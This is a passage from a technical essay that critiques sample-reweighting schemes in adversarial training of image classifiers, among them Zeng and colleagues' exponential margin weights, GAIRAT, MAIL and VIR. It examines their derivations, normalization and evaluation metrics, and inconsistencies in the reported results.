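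The rule isn't based on observed attacks. *Stratified Learning* lists several ways to estimate an importance weight, such as estimating the two densities separately or fitting their ratio directly, but all of them need some information about the target distribution, which here would be something like a log of real attacks. Zeng and colleagues have no such information, and they say it is impossible to know the distribution of adversarial examples at test time.

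Their stated requirements don't single out the exponential either, since any function that falls as the margin rises would meet them. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same margin but passes it through an S-shaped curve, which levels off for the hardest examples, where the exponential keeps rising. Each curve describes a different attacker, and the derivation gives no reason to choose one over the other.

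Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, criticize both formulas as predefined heuristics. They also found that attacks often push an image into a class other than the one with the smallest margin on the clean image. This is a problem for weights based on clean margins, but less so for those of Zeng and colleagues, who measure the margin after the attack.

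The paper's title describes the weighted risk as "learnable", a word that is easy to misread here. The weights change during training because the model's margins change, but α and the exponential form stay fixed. If real attackers targeted only stop signs, the weights would not adapt to that, because the training loop contains no information about attackers.

The exponential also doesn't describe an attacker with full access to the model. A positive margin on the altered image means that the attack failed, and someone who can compute margins knows this before submitting anything. Yet the attacker with α = 2 in the three-image example makes 27% of the attempts with images that don't fool the model. The exponential might instead describe a person with rough knowledge of which images are vulnerable.

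A fully informed attacker would submit only images the model gets wrong, so every imperfect classifier would have zero accuracy on them. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a version of this attack that needs no perturbation, in which the attacker submits test images until the model gets one wrong. Raising α moves the assumed attacker toward submitting only failures, and in the limit only the image with the lowest margin has any weight. So α expresses how selective the attacker is, from picking images at random to picking only the worst case, and the argument gives no way to choose its value.

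The strength of the weighting depends heavily on α. Margins lie between −1 and 1, so the largest possible weight is exp(2α) times the smallest. This factor is about 55 with α = 2 but only 1.22 with α = 0.1. In the three-image example, α = 0.1 would give nearly equal shares of 31%, 33% and 35%.

Zeng and colleagues varied α between 0.01 and 0.1 when they added weights to PGD-based training on CIFAR-10. (One of their tables lists α = 2 for a model whose accuracies exactly match those listed elsewhere for α = 0.1, so the 2 is probably a misprint.) With TRADES, they used values up to 2 on CIFAR-10 and up to 5 on Tiny ImageNet.

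*Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) notes that guarantees for importance weighting require the squared weights to have a finite average. Exponential margin weights always meet this condition because their range is limited. They can still reduce the effective sample size, which by the usual rule of thumb is 1.7 for the three images with α = 2.

Distributionally robust optimization would avoid committing to a single attacker, but Zeng and colleagues considered it expensive for practical models and datasets.

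### Weights that don't average 1

Importance weights must average 1 over the clean data, but the exponential weights generally don't. Zeng and colleagues state in their appendix that they don't normalize them. In the three-image example the weights average 1.25, so the weighted loss is 1.43, whereas the loss under the assumed attacker is 1.14.

A constant factor would be harmless, but here the factor depends on the model. Write Z(θ) for the average of exp(−α · margin) over the clean distribution and R_q(θ) for the risk under the assumed attacker. The training objective is then

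Z(θ) · R_q(θ)

Training can lower this product by reducing the loss on the attacked examples or by raising margins so that Z falls. The two often happen together, but the parameters that minimize the product aren't generally the ones that minimize R_q.

The missing normalization also changes the size of the training steps. If every altered image in a batch had a margin of 0.5, then α = 2 would give them all a weight of 0.37. The images would still count equally, but the gradient would shrink to 37% of its unweighted size. Early in training, when many margins are negative, the weights enlarge the gradient instead. Comparing weighted with unweighted training therefore partly compares different learning-rate schedules.

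Wang and colleagues avoid this by computing the weights in a separate step and rescaling them to a fixed total, which keeps the weighted risk on the same scale as the unweighted one. The mini-batch proof by Zeng and colleagues works because, without normalization, each example's weight depends only on that example. Rescaling within a batch introduces a small bias into the batch average, because each weight then also depends on the other images in the batch.

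### The weight inside the attack

The algorithm uses the weight in the parameter update and also in the attack, where PGD increases the product of weight and loss. With two classes, the weight does not change which perturbation is worst. Let c be the model's probability for the correct class. The loss is −ln c, and the margin is c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1, so the weight is exp(−α(2c − 1)). The weight and the loss are both positive and rise as c falls, so the perturbation with the smallest c maximizes their product as well as the loss alone.

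Even the individual PGD steps are the same, apart from rounding errors, when both attacks start from the same point. The gradient of the weighted loss is a positive multiple of the gradient of the plain loss, and PGD uses only the sign of the gradient.

With three or more classes they can differ, because the loss depends only on the correct class while the margin also depends on the strongest wrong one. Suppose PGD has to choose between two altered versions of a cat picture:

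| Probabilities for cat, dog, horse | Prediction | Margin | Loss | Weight × loss, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | cat | 0.01 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 0.36, 0.62, 0.02 | dog | −0.26 | 1.02 | 1.72 |

The plain attack selects the version with the higher loss, which the model still classifies correctly, while the weighted attack selects the version that the model misclassifies. So the weight can make the attack better at finding misclassified versions, which is a separate benefit from correcting the distribution. In the repaired formula, the weight changes T as well as q/p. With α = 0.1, however, both attacks would select the same version.

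### The weight inside the parameter update

Importance weighting gives an unbiased estimate of the target risk for any fixed model, but training changes the model, and the weights depend on the model. The algorithm as printed takes the gradient of the whole product of weight and loss, so it differentiates the weight too. By the product rule, with m for the margin,

∇(s · L) = s · ∇L + L · ∇s = s · ∇L − α · s · L · ∇m

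The term s · ∇L is the ordinary weighted gradient. The other term pushes towards a larger margin, more strongly for examples with a larger weight and loss. The importance-weighting identity does not require this second term.

With two classes, an image with margin m has loss −ln((1 + m)/2). The table compares the size of the gradient with respect to m under ordinary training, weighted training that treats the weight as a constant, and the update as printed, all with α = 2.

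| Margin | Weight | Pull, unweighted | Pull, weight held constant | Pull, weight differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 1.72 |
| −0.5 | 2.72 | 2.00 | 5.44 | 12.97 |

In ordinary training, the misclassified image already contributes 3.6 times as much to the gradient as the safe one, because its loss is steeper. Weighting raises this ratio to about 48 if the weights are treated as constants, and to about 84 if they are differentiated. Differentiating the weights adds an extra term, which makes up more than half of the misclassified image's total contribution. The method as printed therefore emphasizes that image considerably more than the weights alone would, at least at this value of α. At α = 0.1 the extra term is small.

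*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) presents theory for training on data that changes in response to the model. For example, a bank that uses the number of open credit lines to predict defaults may lead customers to open more of them. The full gradient has one part for the loss on the current data and another for the change in the data. Ignoring the second part can lead to the wrong answer, as in one of the paper's examples, where the method that ignores it, if it converges, reaches a parameter value twice as large as the best one.

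So one might defend the extra push as the part that accounts for the attacker's reaction. But it isn't the right one, because it leaves out the normalization. The attacker's probabilities must sum to 1, so an attempt on one image is an attempt not made on another. Let w_i be the normalized weight of image i and R_q the attacker's average loss. The correct second part of the gradient, which comes from the change in the probabilities, is

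−α · Σ w_i · (L_i − R_q) · ∇m_i

Gradient descent on this part raises the margins of images whose loss is above the attacker's average and lowers the margins of those below it. In the three-image example, the two correctly classified images have losses of 0.11 and 0.60, both below the attacker's average of 1.14. If the three margins could move freely, this effect would outweigh the ordinary pull on both images, and the full gradient would lower their margins.

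The mathematics is correct, but this is a bad defence. Making the safe images look more vulnerable draws the assumed attacker's attempts away from the image that fools the model. A real attacker doesn't follow the exponential rule and would not be diverted. The extra push in the unnormalized update by Zeng and colleagues always raises margins, so the missing normalization does some good here.

The simplest fix is to normalize the weights and treat them as constants in the update. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) does this for a related problem, using a density ratio with the same altered input in its numerator and denominator. Doing the same with the margin weights would keep q/p as a correction for which examples the attacker picks, without the extra push on the margins or the incentive to create decoys.

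## Tests against an attacker who chooses vulnerable examples

Ordinary robust accuracy counts every test image once, so it doesn't measure how well a model does against an attacker who prefers vulnerable images. Zeng and colleagues introduced two scores that do, and used them to compare models trained with and without their exponential margin weights. The weighted models did better in every comparison in the main results. However, a model can raise both scores just by becoming less confident, and lower confidence probably explains most of the best-known gain.

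### The three accuracies

Each score is based on attacking every test image and checking whether the model still classifies it correctly. The scores differ in how the attack alters the images and in how much each image counts.

- Uniform accuracy is the usual robust accuracy. PGD raises the ordinary loss, and every image counts equally.
- Weighted-sampling accuracy uses the same kind of perturbation, but the attacker picks image i with probability exp(−α · margin_i) / Σ exp(−α · margin_j), where the margins come from the altered images.
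- Fully weighted accuracy uses the same sampling rule, but PGD also raises the product of weight and loss, as in weighted training.

In the earlier three-image example, the uniform accuracy is 67% and the weighted-sampling accuracy with α = 2 is 27%.

Below, the test alpha is the value of α in these scores, and the training alpha is the value in the training weights.

In the longer version of the paper, the formulas for both new scores also divide by the number of test images. Zeng and colleagues can't have computed the scores that way, because the probabilities already sum to 1, so with 10,000 test images no model could score above 0.01%. The AAAI version drops the division.

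### Results on three datasets

The experiments used a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The test attack was PGD, with 40 steps and a perturbation limit of 0.3 on MNIST, 20 steps and 0.031 on CIFAR-10, and 10 steps and 0.016 on Tiny ImageNet, where pixel values range from 0 to 1 on all three datasets. The table shows results at a test alpha of 2, with the unweighted model's result before each arrow and the weighted model's after it.

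| Dataset and base method | Uniform | Weighted sampling | Fully weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD | 93.95% → 95.22% | 35.32% → 44.96% | 35.04% → 44.70% |
| MNIST, TRADES | 95.59% → 95.20% | 52.15% → 66.71% | 51.52% → 65.61% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 49.29% → 49.53% | 11.66% → 13.19% | 9.72% → 10.81% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.38% → 54.10% | 19.78% → 23.62% | 17.14% → 19.79% |
| Tiny ImageNet, PGD | 22.27% → 22.75% | 9.04% → 11.80% | 7.32% → 9.66% |
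| Tiny ImageNet, TRADES | 27.90% → 28.16% | 15.33% → 17.79% | 12.58% → 15.01% |

Weighting raised the weighted-sampling accuracy by 1.5 to 14.6 points and barely changed the uniform accuracy. It also did little harm to accuracy on clean images. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.93% to 83.41%.

The unweighted TRADES model's accuracy falls from 53.38% to 19.78% almost entirely because the evaluation counts the model's failures more often than its successes. Zeng and colleagues attribute the fall to a stronger attack, but the perturbations behind the 19.78% are ordinary.

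### Missing repeats and inconsistent figures

Neither version of the paper reports random seeds, repeated runs or error bars, and neither uses AutoAttack. The lack of repeats matters because the paper's tables suggest that chance differences between training runs are large.

At a training alpha of 0.01, the largest possible weight is only 2% above the smallest, so the training is almost the same as ordinary adversarial training. On MNIST, the PGD model trained with this alpha had a weighted-sampling accuracy of 39.35%, 4 points above the unweighted model. On CIFAR-10, with a quarter of the usual perturbation limit at test time, accuracy was 3.1 points higher with the same alpha. I expect weights this close to equal to have almost no effect, so most of these gains are probably noise. The headline gain, 3.84 points with TRADES on CIFAR-10, is about the same size.

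More than a single pair of runs supports that gain. Weighted-sampling accuracy rose with each increase in the training alpha, from 19.78% at alpha 0 to 20.29% at 0.1, 21.46% at 1.0, 22.68% at 1.5 and 23.62% at 2.0. If the weights had no effect, five runs would fall in that order about once in 120 tries.

The tables are also inconsistent about which models they describe. The AAAI version also contains the probable misprint mentioned earlier, a training alpha of 2.0 instead of 0.1 for PGD training on CIFAR-10, and doesn't explain it. Three tables in the longer version's appendix support the value of 0.1. Similarly, one PGD model for MNIST has a training alpha of 0.5 in two tables and 0.1 in a third.

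At a test alpha of 0.1, the appendix lists a weighted-sampling accuracy of 43.91% for a model that gets 49.08% of the altered images right. That is impossible if the two adjacent columns describe the same altered images. At this alpha, no image can have more than 1.22 times the weight of another, so the model's weighted-sampling accuracy must be at least 44.11%, even if all its right answers have a margin of 1 and all its wrong ones a margin of −1.

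The most likely explanation is that the weighted scores come from a stronger run of PGD than the uniform ones. Going from 20 to 100 steps lowers the unweighted TRADES model's uniform accuracy from 53.38% to 51.44%, but its weighted-sampling accuracy at a test alpha of 1 barely changes (33.36% and 33.42%). A stronger run would make the contrast between the uniform and weighted columns slightly too large. It shouldn't much affect the comparison between weighted and unweighted models, assuming Zeng and colleagues evaluated both the same way.

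### Lower confidence raises the score

The bigger problem is that the sampling weights come from the model under test. Each model therefore faces a different attacker, and a less confident model faces a less selective one.

Suppose two models each get half of the altered images right. The confident model has a margin of 0.8 on every image it gets right and −0.8 on every image it gets wrong. The unsure model has margins of 0.1 and −0.1. At a test alpha of 2, their weighted-sampling accuracies are

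confident: exp(−1.6) / (exp(−1.6) + exp(1.6)) = 3.9%

unsure: exp(−0.2) / (exp(−0.2) + exp(0.2)) = 40.1%

The unsure model scores ten times as high but makes the same number of mistakes. With two classes, dividing the confident model's logits by about 11 turns it into the unsure one. The division changes none of the model's decisions, so every adversarial example that worked before still works.

A model's weighted-sampling accuracy can fall even when the model improves. If the unsure model raised its margin from 0.1 to 0.8 on the images it gets right and changed nothing else, its weighted-sampling accuracy would drop from 40.1% to 14.2%, because the attacker would pick those images less often and the images that already fool the model more often.

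How much of the CIFAR-10 gain comes from this? Let A be the share of altered images that the model gets right, and let r be the average weight of the images it gets wrong divided by the average weight of those it gets right. Then

weighted-sampling accuracy = A / (A + (1 − A) · r)

For the unweighted TRADES model, A = 0.5338 and a score of 19.78% give r = 4.64. If weighted training had raised A to 0.5410 without changing r, the score would have risen only to 20.24%. So the additional correct answers explain about 0.5 of the 3.84 points, and the change in margins explains the rest. Using the 100-step uniform accuracies instead raises the 0.5 to about 0.6.

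Zeng and colleagues also plotted the sampling probabilities and found that they move closer together as the training alpha rises. They take this as a sign that the attacker can no longer concentrate on vulnerable images, but shrinking every margin towards zero would produce the same plot.

Smaller differences in margin might make vulnerable images harder to pick out for an attacker who follows the exponential rule with a fixed α. But the attacker could raise α, and anyone who can compute margins can also sort by them. In the two-class case, dividing the raw scores by a constant leaves that order unchanged. Dividing the unweighted TRADES model's scores by a large enough constant would move its weighted-sampling accuracy close to its uniform accuracy, far above the 23.62% that weighted training achieved.

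A fairer test would use the same attacker against every model. For example, it could take the sampling probabilities from a separate reference model, or count the successful attacks on each model within a fixed number of attempts.

### Margin-loss attacks and the chi-squared test

The appendix contains two further tests. In one of them, PGD raises a loss based on the margin instead of the usual classification loss. Zeng and colleagues ran this attack on CIFAR-10 at a test alpha of 1, and it removed the TRADES gain:

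| TRADES model | Uniform, usual loss | Uniform, margin loss | Weighted sampling, usual loss | Weighted sampling, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 53.38% | 49.50% | 33.36% | 25.64% |
| Training alpha 0.1 | 54.10% | 50.34% | 34.03% | 26.14% |
| Training alpha 2.0 | 54.10% | 48.95% | 36.36% | 25.70% |

These results use 20 attack steps, and using 100 changed the margin-loss figures by at most 0.03 points. Compared with the unweighted model, the strongly weighted model gained 3 points of weighted-sampling accuracy under the usual attack but only 0.06 under the margin-loss attack, which also left it with lower uniform accuracy. Part of its apparent robustness therefore came from the usual attack missing some of its failures. For PGD training, weighted-sampling accuracy still rose by 0.9 points under the margin-loss attack, from 17.62% to 18.53%, with no change in uniform accuracy.

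The other test borrows its attacker from distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains or tests a model on the worst distribution within some distance of the data. With N test images, the attacker chooses weights w_i to solve

maximize Σ w_i · L_i, subject to Σ w_i = 1, w_i ≥ 0 and ½ · Σ (w_i − 1/N)² ≤ ρ/N

The last condition limits the chi-squared distance from equal weights, and a larger ρ allows a more selective attacker. Zeng and colleagues found that their model, trained with an alpha of 2, had a lower weighted loss than the baseline at every ρ they tried.

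This is a better design, because a model can't make the attacker less selective by becoming less confident. With ρ = 0.08, both the confident and the unsure model from the earlier example are 30% accurate. But the loss still depends on confidence. With the same ρ and two classes, it is 1.64 for the confident model and 0.74 for the unsure one. So a lower loss in this test doesn't show that the weighted model makes fewer mistakes. Accuracy under the same weights would be much more informative.

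### Who chooses the inputs

Some real attackers can choose what to alter, like the person in the last section who would post any objectionable picture. Gilmer and colleagues also describe a group of people that a face-recognition system should keep out of a building. If the group only needs to get one person inside, it can send whoever is easiest to disguise. Spammers and malware authors have even more freedom, since they can write a new message or program from scratch.

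Attackers who can choose the starting image rarely need to keep their changes tiny. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attack would have to be indistinguishable from the original input and couldn't find a convincing one. Zeng and colleagues let the attacker choose the starting image but still limit the change to about 8/255. This helps isolate the effect of selection, but I don't know of a realistic attacker who fits both conditions.

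The attacker also needs to know which images are vulnerable. Computing the margin exactly requires the model's output probabilities and the correct label, and the attack itself requires gradients. Zeng and colleagues assume full access to the model, which provides everything except the label. But as the last section explained, an attacker with full access would simply discard the failed attempts.

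An attacker who can only query the model may still be able to choose vulnerable examples. In *Adversaries Don’t Care About Averages*, Suya, Evans and Tian hypothesized that some images take far more queries to attack than others, and that an attacker can efficiently identify those that take few. Suya, Chi and colleagues (2020) then developed a way to prioritize starting images in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*. They concluded that an attacker who needs only a few adversarial examples, and has many equally useful images to start from, may need orders of magnitude fewer queries per success than the average.

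This is good evidence that selection matters, and it predates the weighted training method. It also suggests a more natural score, the number of queries per successful attack. The attacker in *Hybrid Batch Attacks* keeps attacking promising images until some attacks succeed, whereas under the exponential rule the attacker returns to images that have already failed.

Choosing vulnerable examples is harder without feedback from the target. An attacker could build a substitute model and hope that examples which fool it also fool the target. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that predicting whether a particular example will transfer to the target is practically impossible without full knowledge of the target's parameters. This is a major obstacle if a single failure has serious consequences, such as a website banning the attacker's account. It matters less to an attacker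 with many attempts, who only needs to choose somewhat better than at random.

### Choosing the weakest class

An attacker needs much less knowledge to choose examples by class than by margin. *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Sow, Lin and colleagues, 2023) notes that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model can have an average robust accuracy of 49% but only 14% on its weakest class. An attacker who knows only that the model is bad at cats could succeed much more often than average by choosing cat images.

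Sow and colleagues measured accuracy under 20-step PGD on the most vulnerable 30% of classes, or three classes on CIFAR-10. The unweighted model scored 28.35%, and the model trained with Zeng and colleagues' margin weights scored 31.24%. Accuracy depends only on whether each answer is right, so lower confidence doesn't raise it directly. The gain is the best sign so far that the margin weights protect some vulnerable images, although it comes from one comparison under one attack.

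The same comparison includes the missing AutoAttack result, on which the weighted model did worse, scoring 40.9% against the unweighted model's 45.22%. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) similarly says that some reweighting methods do quite poorly against strong attacks, and proposes varying the perturbation limit, instead of the loss weight, between examples.

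I would be careful with the 40.9%, however. For the weighted model, Sow and colleagues list clean and PGD accuracies of 81.6% and 49.53%, exactly what Zeng and colleagues reported at a training alpha of 0.1. Weights that mild should make little difference, and that model had the same uniform accuracy as the unweighted one under the margin-loss attack. A loss of more than 4 points under AutoAttack would be surprising, so the 40.9% may come from a model trained with a larger alpha.

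## Measuring closeness to the decision boundary and turning it into weights

A weighting scheme needs a measurement of each image and a function that turns the measurement into a weight. Zeng and colleagues measured the probability margin after the attack and used an exponential function to turn it into a weight. GAIRAT and MAIL, the two schemes most often used for comparison in later work, take different measurements but use nearly the same function, an S-shaped curve that can give one image thousands of times the weight of another.

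### Counting PGD steps

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT) counts how many PGD steps each training image withstands. The attack runs for a fixed K steps, usually 10, and before each step the algorithm checks whether the model still classifies the current version of the image correctly. The count κ (kappa) is the number of checks at which it does. An image that the model misclassifies before any attack has a count of 0, one that it misclassifies after the first step has a count of 1, and one that it classifies correctly throughout has a count of K. Counting adds almost no computation, because PGD runs the model at every step anyway.

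The weight is

w = ( 1 + tanh( λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K) ) ) / 2

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number λ, unrelated to the λ in TRADES, shifts the curve. Lowering it means that an image has to fall sooner to get a large weight, and raising it far enough makes all the weights equal, which is ordinary adversarial training.

The paper calls the best choice of function an open question and also tries a straight line, 1 − κ/(K + 1), and a sigmoid, σ(λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). With K = 10, the weights are:

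| Count | tanh, λ = 0 | tanh, λ = −1 | Sigmoid, λ = 0 | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99995 | 0.9997 | 0.993 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.0025 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.000006 | 0.007 | 0.09 |

The tanh and sigmoid versions are the same curve at two levels of steepness, because (1 + tanh z)/2 equals σ(2z). The tanh version had the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD, and lowering λ raised it even higher but reduced clean accuracy further. So the PGD results looked better as the weights became more extreme.

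GAIRAT then divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch, so only the ratios between weights matter. Suppose a batch has one image with a count of 0 and 100 images with a count of 10. With λ = 0, the image with a count of 0 gets 99.5% of the total weight.

The counts mean little early in training because the model has not yet learned much, so GAIRAT sets every weight to 1 during a burn-in period. A shorter burn-in raised PGD accuracy more but also lowered clean accuracy slightly more. The main results, for a large network on CIFAR-10, use λ = 0 and a burn-in of 60 epochs out of 120 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The version combined with TRADES uses λ = −1 and a burn-in of 75 epochs out of 100. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) gives GAIRAT's setting as λ = −1, which doesn't match the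 λ = 0 used for the main results.

The paper treats the count times the step size as an approximate distance from the clean image to the decision boundary. This can only work for low counts. In the main experiments, PGD moves each pixel value by 0.007 per step and keeps it within 0.031 of its original value, so it can reach the edge of the allowed range in five steps. A count of 9 means that PGD spent several steps moving along the edge before it crossed the boundary. It doesn't mean that the boundary is 0.063 away, since that distance is beyond the 0.031 limit.

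### Replacing counts with margins

One of Wang and colleagues' two objections to step counts is that they take few values (11 when K is 10) and the highest is ambiguous. On CIFAR-10, they found that most images with a count of 10 were safe but some were still vulnerable, and GAIRAT gives all of them almost no weight. Some of this ambiguity comes from the algorithm, which makes its last check before the last step, so an image that is first misclassified after the tenth step gets the same count as one that is never misclassified.

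Wang and colleagues also object that the count depends on the path the attack takes. In their example, an image survived 50 steps of ordinary PGD, though its loss stopped rising at about step 14. By that count, it was as safe as possible. But an improved PGD, which adds momentum and searches for the best step size each time, fooled the model on the same image at step 15. They point out that switching GAIRAT to the improved attack wouldn't solve the problem, because its steps differ in length, so counting them is an even worse measure of distance.

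Their own method, MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning), replaces the count with a probability margin. They define three versions:

- the margin of the clean image,
- the margin of the altered image,
- the drop in the correct class's probability between the clean image and the version at which PGD first succeeds.

The third version has a flaw. If PGD never succeeds, the formula uses the final altered image instead. A very safe image whose probability drops from 0.99 to 0.97 then scores 0.02, and MAIL gives it a large weight because its score is low. Wang and colleagues mostly left this version out of their experiments, but they did so because its range differs from that of the other two.

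The weight is a sigmoid of the margin m:

w = σ( −γ · (m − β) )

The slope γ sets how sharply the weight falls as the margin rises, and the bias β is the margin at which the weight is one half. MAIL rescales the weights to average 1 in each batch and has a burn-in of 74 epochs. The published settings are γ = 10 and β = −0.5 with ordinary adversarial training (MAIL-AT), and γ = 2 and β = 0 with TRADES (MAIL-TRADES).

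In a direct comparison on CIFAR-10, margins did better than counts. With ordinary adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.3% with counts, 44.3% with clean margins and 44.1% with altered margins. With TRADES, it was 44.4% with counts and 50.6% with altered margins. But the TRADES comparison also changes which part of the loss is weighted, since GAIRAT's weights multiply the clean loss and MAIL's multiply the penalty for differing predictions.

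It is less clear that the two objections explain the difference. Wang and colleagues also tried a step function with only two weights, one four times the other, and it reached 50.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 50.6% for the smooth curve. So having few values isn't much of a handicap in itself. They tried a hinge function as well, which reached only 43.4%, but the formula they print for it gives zero weight to vulnerable images and the most weight to the safest ones, so that result is weak evidence about the shape of the curve.

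The margin of an altered image also depends partly on the attack, because it is measured where PGD ended up, though the route PGD took there doesn't matter. If PGD gets stuck, as it did in the 50-step example, the margin is measured at that point. The clean margin involves no attack and did about as well.

Wang and colleagues compute margins from probabilities because raw scores (the model's outputs before it converts them to probabilities) can have very different scales for different classes. With TRADES, raw-score margins gave 49.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.4 points less than probability margins.

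### The wrong side of the boundary

Both papers describe their weights as emphasizing images near the decision boundary, but MAIL's published settings do something else. The table also includes Zeng and colleagues' exponential weight.

| Margin | MAIL-AT | MAIL-TRADES | Exponential, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 6.05 |
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

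An image exactly on the boundary has a margin of 0, and MAIL-AT gives it less than a hundredth of the weight of an image that the model gets badly wrong. Suppose a batch of 100 altered images has 50 with a margin of 0.5, 30 with a margin of 0 and 20 with a margin of −0.9. Under MAIL-AT, the 20 misclassified images get 99% of the total weight and the 30 on the boundary share the remaining 1%. By the usual rule of thumb, the effective sample size is about 20. MAIL-TRADES spreads the weight much more evenly, giving the three groups 29%, 33% and 38%, and the effective sample size is about 80.

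This is deliberate. Wang and colleagues write that images in the "wrong-prediction area" are the most critical and should have the largest weights. Describing the weights in terms of closeness is also partly right, because MAIL-AT measures the margin after the attack. If the model classifies a clean image correctly and its altered version has a margin of −0.9, the clean image must lie within the perturbation limit of the boundary. But an image that the model gets badly wrong without any attack can have the same margin, and MAIL-AT gives both the same weight. Images that the attack only just moves to the boundary get a weight of 0.007, even though a small improvement would make the model robust on them.

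GAIRAT's weights stop rising sooner, because a count can't go below 0. Every image the model misclassifies before the attack gets the same maximum weight, however wrong the model is. The paper mentions the option of discarding images far on the wrong side of the boundary as outliers, but GAIRAT keeps them.

A rule that really favours the boundary looks different. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, measure the margin in raw scores and give each image a weight of

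1 / ( |margin| + a small constant )

Margins of 4 and −4 both give a weight of about 0.25, and a margin of 0.1 gives about 10. The method uses these weights to choose which images to attack and leaves the loss weights unchanged. In each batch, it draws a quarter of the images with probabilities proportional to the weights, runs PGD on those, and uses the rest only as clean examples.

On CIFAR-10, this gave an accuracy of 40.3% under PGD, compared with 38.0% for attacking every image and 30.2% for attacking a random quarter. Training took 199 minutes instead of 256. The experiments are small, and the published tables contain no AutoAttack results or repeated runs. They also don't include a rule that favours the wrong side of the boundary, so they can't show which kind of weight is better. But they suggest that the choice of images matters a lot when the training budget covers only some of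 them.

The choice also matters for mislabelled images. If someone has labelled a dog "cat", a good model gives "cat" a low probability, so the margin is close to −1 and MAIL-AT gives the image nearly the maximum weight. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be more vulnerable to label errors than ordinary adversarial training. Ye and colleagues' rule would rarely select such an image for attack. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang and colleagues go further and use loss weights that fall as the loss rises.

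### The blocking effect

A misclassified image already has a larger loss than a safe one, but *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* argues that it also needs a larger weight because of what the paper calls the blocking effect.

In ordinary training, an example's loss is a reasonable guide to its importance. The support vector machine is the clearest case. Points far on the correct side of its boundary have zero loss, and only points that are close to the boundary or misclassified determine where it lies. Later methods that concentrate on hard examples, such as focal loss, also use the model's loss to identify them.

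In adversarial training, according to the paper, losses become less useful for telling important images from unimportant ones as training goes on. This is because the attack searches for the largest loss it can find around each image, and the model learns to prevent large losses. GAIRAT therefore measures difficulty by how quickly an attack succeeds and weights each image's loss accordingly.

This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how far the losses converge. Even if they do, the weight can still be computed from the loss, as MAIL-AT shows. With two classes, the margin of the altered image is another way of writing its loss, so MAIL-AT's weight is a function of the loss and adds no new information about the image.

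The weight increases the contrast between images. Suppose that, after the attack, one image has a probability of 0.6 for the correct class and another has 0.4. With two classes, their losses are 0.51 and 0.92, a ratio of 1.8. Their margins are 0.2 and −0.2, for which MAIL-AT gives weights of 0.0009 and 0.047, a ratio of 52. A steep function of the loss can therefore undo the convergence known as the blocking effect. Since margins did better than step counts in the comparison above, there is little sign that closeness needs to be measured separately from the loss.

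The paper's other reason for unequal weights, limited network capacity, doesn't depend on the blocking effect.

### Vulnerability and information loss

Fakorede and colleagues object that MAIL ignores how vulnerable the clean image is. This is true of the version that uses altered margins, which Wang and colleagues used in their main experiments, but not of the version that uses clean margins. Their own scheme, vulnerability-aware instance reweighting (VIR), combines a measurement of the clean image with a measurement of what the attack does to it:

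w = α · exp(−γ · p) · D + β

Here p is the model's probability for the correct class on the clean image, so the exponential is larger for images about which the model is unsure or wrong. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's predictions f on the clean image x and the altered image x′,

D = Σ f_k(x) · ln( f_k(x) / f_k(x′) )

where the sum runs over the classes k. It is 0 if the attack doesn't change the predictions and grows as they move apart. Fakorede and colleagues call it information loss, on the view that an attack destroys some of the features by which the model recognizes the class, and destroys more of them in some images than in others. TRADES uses the same quantity as a penalty, but here it only sets the size of the weight, and the parameter update ignores its gradient. The constant β keeps the weights of safe images from falling to almost nothing.

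With ordinary adversarial training (VIR-AT), the settings are α = 7, γ = 10 and β = 0.007. With TRADES (VIR-TRADES), they are α = 8, γ = 3 and β = 1.6. The table gives the weights for three images in a two-class problem.

| Probability of the correct class, clean → altered | Information loss | VIR-AT | VIR-TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 → 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.0072 | 1.72 |
| 0.5 → 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.018 | 2.00 |
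| 0.1 → 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 2.10 |

The last image has the lowest information loss, because its probability was already so low that it could not fall much further. It still gets the largest weight, so VIR also favours images on the wrong side of the boundary, though less strongly than MAIL-AT. The last image has 31 times the weight of the first under VIR-AT, and more than 1,000 times under MAIL-AT. Fakorede and colleagues think that earlier schemes reduced the influence of the less vulnerable images too much.

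The two parts of the weight work better together than separately. With ordinary adversarial training, PGD accuracy was 51.6% without weights, 51.2% with information loss alone, 54.5% with vulnerability alone, and 56.4% with the full weight.

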